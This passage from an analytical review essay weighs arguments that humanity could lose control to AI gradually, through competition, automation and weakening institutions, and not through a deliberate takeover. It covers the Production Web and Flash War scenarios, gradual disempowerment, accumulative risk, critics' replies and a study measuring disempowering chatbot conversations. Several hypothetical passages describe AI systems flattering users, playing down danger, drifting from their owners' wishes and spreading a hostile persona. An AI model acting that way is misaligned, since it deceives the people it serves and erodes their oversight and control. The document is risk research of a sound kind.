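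Critch draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents come from tightly coupled systems, in which a fault in one part quickly affects the others. Critch suspects that tight coupling leads to more of it, because engineers often fix the problems it causes by adding more connections. He also notes that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and he wants AI developers to learn from them. Their record suggests that serious accidents can be avoided, at least where an organisation has time to build good habits, though competition may take that time away.

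### Would loyal AI prevent it?

Commenters on Critch's post argued at length, mainly about whether such catastrophes could happen if each AI did what its owner wanted. Carl Shulman thought this kind of intent alignment would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk". He argued that honest and capable AI advisers would warn government leaders that an unregulated race was about to kill them along with everyone else. The United States, its allies and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output, so a few governments could agree to slow down and force companies to obey. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which requires leaders to care about their own survival but not to be especially altruistic. He accepted that the situation might change if AI let small countries or companies match the great powers.

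Jesse Clifton, in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, offered a counterexample based on the Flash War. Leaders hand over military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but worse at bargaining than everyone believes. The systems try to serve their owners throughout, but they recommend commitments to retaliate instantly and sincerely tell their leaders that this is the safest strategy. Something triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

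Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems, and expected an AI powerful enough for the job to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. Clifton answered that leaders might see a system excel at other things and wrongly assume that it was good at forecasting too. Both points have some force, because an AI that can negotiate and persuade should be able to warn of a war, but there have been few great-power crises to test its warnings against. The systems in Clifton's example do plan, though they do not seek power for themselves, so the example adds nothing to the case about AI that cannot plan.

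Christiano objected to the Production Web by asking why a company's AI would let its shareholders starve if it served them. He thought an AI that kept the board content while drifting away from what the board wanted was a standard example of misalignment. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can erode it with the board's consent. In his account, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board members to check its decisions with them. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. It warns that it will then serve the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board wants the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch calls this a bargaining failure and thinks research on how companies and countries can make such agreements deserves more attention.

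Christiano also argued that ignoring human values brings only a small competitive advantage. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average, but one person saves 95% and spends the rest on things that person values. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half.

The loss is smaller if growth is proportional to saving. The 95% saver's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000 raised to the power 95/99, or about 6,900, so they keep about 69% of their original share. This strengthens Christiano's point, but the result depends heavily on how much human values cost, since someone who saved only 50% would keep about 1% of their original share.

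Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He expected the damage earlier, when companies would be competing to act fastest and the main drawback of human supervision would be delay. The distinction is reasonable, since a company that waits a day for approval might lose every deal to one that does not. But Critch did not estimate how large the speed advantage would be or how long it would last, and his scenario works only if the advantage persists after people have begun to see the danger.

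Critch's personal judgement was that there is at least a 10% chance of an involuntary human extinction this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. He also accepted another commenter's view that the Production Web would be much less plausible if people solved either alignment or coordination. Solving alignment alone might therefore be enough, though Critch thought companies would work on alignment anyway and neglect coordination.

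### Killing without a plan to kill everyone

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman classify scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. They group the scenarios by who, if anyone, intended to kill: states, other institutions, individuals or AI. They don't give probabilities for the scenarios.

One scenario of unintended catastrophe resembles the Production Web and includes robots that gain legal rights and political office. The robots eventually outnumber people as workers, consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve. The robots do plan, since they win debates and run for office, and some of them kill protesters, but the deaths from hunger are a side effect of how the economy works.

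Their scenario for states is closer to the Flash War. Leaders show toughness by programming "red lines" into fleets of drones, which attack automatically when an enemy crosses one. Each counterattack crosses another red line and triggers a larger counterattack. Critch and Tsimerman classify the result as intentional because the countries meant to kill some people, even though nobody meant to kill nearly everyone. This differs mostly in wording from Critch's earlier description, in which no single agent was the cause. In practice, leaders who want to withdraw the red lines look weak to their own citizens, and the drones can keep fighting while those citizens die.

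## Can people lose control by degrees if no AI seeks power?

In Critch's stories, people lose control of the economy long before anyone starves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why that might happen even if no AI tries to take control, and why people might never get it back. Gradual disempowerment is their name for a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. They build the argument from six claims:

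1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
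4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may be better than people at earning the rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. A company can turn wealth into favourable laws, for example, and the laws into more wealth.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

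Most of the argument depends on the difference between explicit and implicit steering. People steer explicitly when they try to change what an institution does, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also steer implicitly, without trying to, because institutions need their cooperation. A dictator who holds no elections still needs soldiers, who might mutiny if he treated their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit steering may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state run without people. Since there are no such examples to study, the evidence has to come from partial cases.

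### Wages, taxes and ideas

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of United States gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to show that today's economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the buyer earned money from an employer who needed their work. If AI does the work instead, workers lose their wages, and companies have less reason to produce what those former workers want.

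Earlier machines also replaced workers, but each took over a narrow task. A calculator does arithmetic while a person decides what to calculate, but AI can increasingly do both. Companies can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to match, which would make people less competitive before AI had those skills.

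The two percentages measure how much the economy depends on people now. If that dependence ended, people could also spend income from investments or state benefits, so we can't tell from the percentages alone what would happen.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that needs little tax from its citizens has less reason to educate them or give them a say, and it can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. AI could reduce citizens' influence more than oil does, because oil states still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders, and automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check.

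Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early sign of this in "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it in early 2023, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The persona had spread partly from one model to another, though it did little harm.

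### Why one failure might spread

Relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one can reduce people's control. If wages disappeared, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would weaken people politically. The government would no longer live on its citizens' taxes, so it would have less need to keep them productive and cooperative, and it could threaten to cut off their payments. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI content creates a similar problem, because it gives officials more power over what citizens hear.

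Companies that profit from replacing people would spend money to keep replacing them. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes, and an AI industry could do the same with far more money.

The redistribution example shows that one remedy has a drawback, not that every remedy fails. If citizens owned shares in the AI companies instead of receiving monthly payments, the government would have less power over them, though they would still rely on it to enforce their ownership.

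### From lost influence to existential catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

People whose share of income shrinks can become worse off in absolute terms if they need something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's total income grows tenfold. They can buy ten times as many manufactured goods if the prices of those goods stay the same, but only a tenth as much land if its price rises a hundredfold with the economy. Food might then become expensive even though the world was very rich. Whether anyone starved would depend on whether people could still pass and enforce a law that reserved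 land for farming.

Relative disempowerment alone is less clearly an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment, and that on many readings the result could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it.

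The argument that a loss of control would be permanent is that past regimes depended on people. Even the worst regimes left people some influence and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. A state and an economy that needed nobody would not have this limit, but they would require machines that could run and repair everything the machines depended on, including mines, power stations and chip factories. Until then, people could still stop the process by refusing to work, so the argument is much weaker for the early stages of automation than for the last.

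Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but give no probability. They quote a 2024 essay in which Critch put the chance of human extinction through this kind of gradual handover at 50%, with most of the danger arising between 2030 and 2040. In 2021 he had put the chance of a similar outcome at 10% or more. The 50% figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has data that could settle it.

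### What the machines would have to do

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people and institutions following their own incentives could cause all this without any "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". The AIs would not have to intend the outcome or coordinate with one another, but they would have to outcompete people in almost every role, including choosing investments, managing supply chains, advising ministers and directing troops. A system that does these jobs well almost certainly plans. It probably has strategic awareness too, because a political or military adviser has to predict the effects of gaining or losing power.

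These systems would therefore have all three of the properties in Carlsmith's argument, but unlike the systems he fears, they would not use those properties to gain power for themselves. The argument that people could lose control by degrees supports the claims that AI could cause a catastrophe without seeking power and that nobody need plan the catastrophe. It gives little support to the claim that AI unable to plan could cause one.

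Simpler programs, such as recommendation systems and face recognition, could cause parts of the process. But as with the Production Web, an economy with only such programs would still need people, who could refuse to continue.

### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route, which does not require AI to be as capable. She contrasts *decisive* risk, in which an extremely powerful AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms wear down society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

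In her scenario, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make more dangerous pathogens, and governments watch their citizens ever more closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. For example, people who trust nothing they read will also distrust instructions during an epidemic.

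Most of these harms need much less capable AI than Kulveit and colleagues assume. Programs that fake videos or recognise faces do not plan, but the job losses and some of the attacks in her scenario probably require systems that do. Her argument therefore comes closer than the others about slow decline to showing that AI unable to plan could contribute to a catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh's account makes a global catastrophe easier to believe than an existential one, because it gives less reason to think the damage would be permanent. She cites cascading failures in power grids and financial markets, which show that a small fault can spread a long way. But engineers repair grids, and markets reopen. A general collapse would also break the supply chains that keep AI running, so AI would probably not stop the survivors from rebuilding.

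In a related paper, *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) asks whether several AI harms could together do far more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He assumes that many governments and companies still share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has insatiable goals. But his scenario includes AI agents that plan, such as an automated chief executive. He tries to show only that a catastrophe from such combined harms is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves aside benefits such as better defences against cyberattacks.

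### Would people notice and stop it?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the damage. People respond to what they expect from AI as well as to what it does, and they form movements to resist it. He finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. His objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and protest and argue that both would lose their force. But they give little reason to think that both would fail everywhere. Jedlička still expects the conflict over AI to cause major disruption.

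AI might also help people notice that they are losing control. Shulman, in his reply to Critch, argues that loyal AI advisers would warn leaders of the danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument and adds that these leaders deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and that a gradual process would leave them time to act.

One reply, from *Memetic Capture* (2026), is that if AI changes what people value, they will think they have changed their own minds and see nothing to resist. That could happen, but it makes the thesis hard to test, since it would be consistent with people being either content or unhappy.

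*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself offers a more concrete reply, a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. Truthful systems are still on sale, but few people want them. Those who do tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. The weakness of this story is that the AI has to serve people imperfectly for a long time, while millions of very capable systems are supposed to be working on that problem. The essay's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

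### Owners, voters and slow institutions

Humanity's share of income need not fall if people stop earning wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Christiano made a similar objection to the Production Web.

Owning capital does not guarantee influence when the economy is changing fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical example from the writer Beren Millidge: England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with great wealth, yet they lost power to entrepreneurs. But because they lost it to other people, the case is better evidence for a change of rulers than for everyone losing power. According to the essay, a change of rulers is also the more likely outcome, with a few owners and officials keeping control while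 most people lose it. If those few could never lose control, the outcome might still be existential, as a permanent tyranny would be.

Voters have another source of influence, because the right to vote does not depend on having a job. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it remains one. That is some evidence that established institutions can survive a large income from oil, though Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections would continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them and to draft and interpret laws. Such delegation could give voters more control if the AI served them well, just as hiring a good lawyer usually gives people more control over their affairs. Much depends on whether voters could tell when the AI had stopped serving them, and replace it.

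Institutions may also change too slowly for AI to displace people soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on technical progress. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Running a company or a ministry is open-ended work, so people may keep those jobs longer than the competition argument suggests.

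But a slow pace protects people better against a sudden takeover than against a gradual one. It gives them more time but doesn't change the incentives to replace them. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as an important source of stability but also say that institutions need serious reform, so the outcome depends largely on how people use the extra time.

### What researchers have measured

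Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, which had stayed near 60% for more than a century when they wrote. A large, lasting fall would suggest that machines were replacing workers, but the income might still go to human shareholders, so the researchers also want statisticians to measure AI's share separately from capital's. A steady labour share would not refute their argument, because in a simplified model they adapted from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

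Surveys of how many businesses use AI are even less informative. They can show how fast AI is spreading, but they count a shop that uses a chatbot to draft emails the same as a bank that lets AI choose its investments. To measure AI's influence, researchers would need to know what fraction of major decisions it makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Kulveit and colleagues propose both measures.

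The most direct data so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team counted a conversation as disempowering if it led someone to hold false beliefs, make judgements that did not reflect their own values, or act against those values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the team mostly measured the *potential* for these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

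Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the team found signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, that the user had acted in ways that did not reflect their values. These last two figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them.

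Among conversations on which users left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who left feedback may also have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. That finding is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment because it suggests that customers may reward AI for taking decisions away from them. It may also mean that some people like to defer.

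The rates cover one company's chatbot over eight days, and are little evidence of who controls the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. But their measure could miss gradual disempowerment entirely. A person with accurate beliefs who always acted on their own values would score well on it, even in a country whose government no longer needed them for anything.
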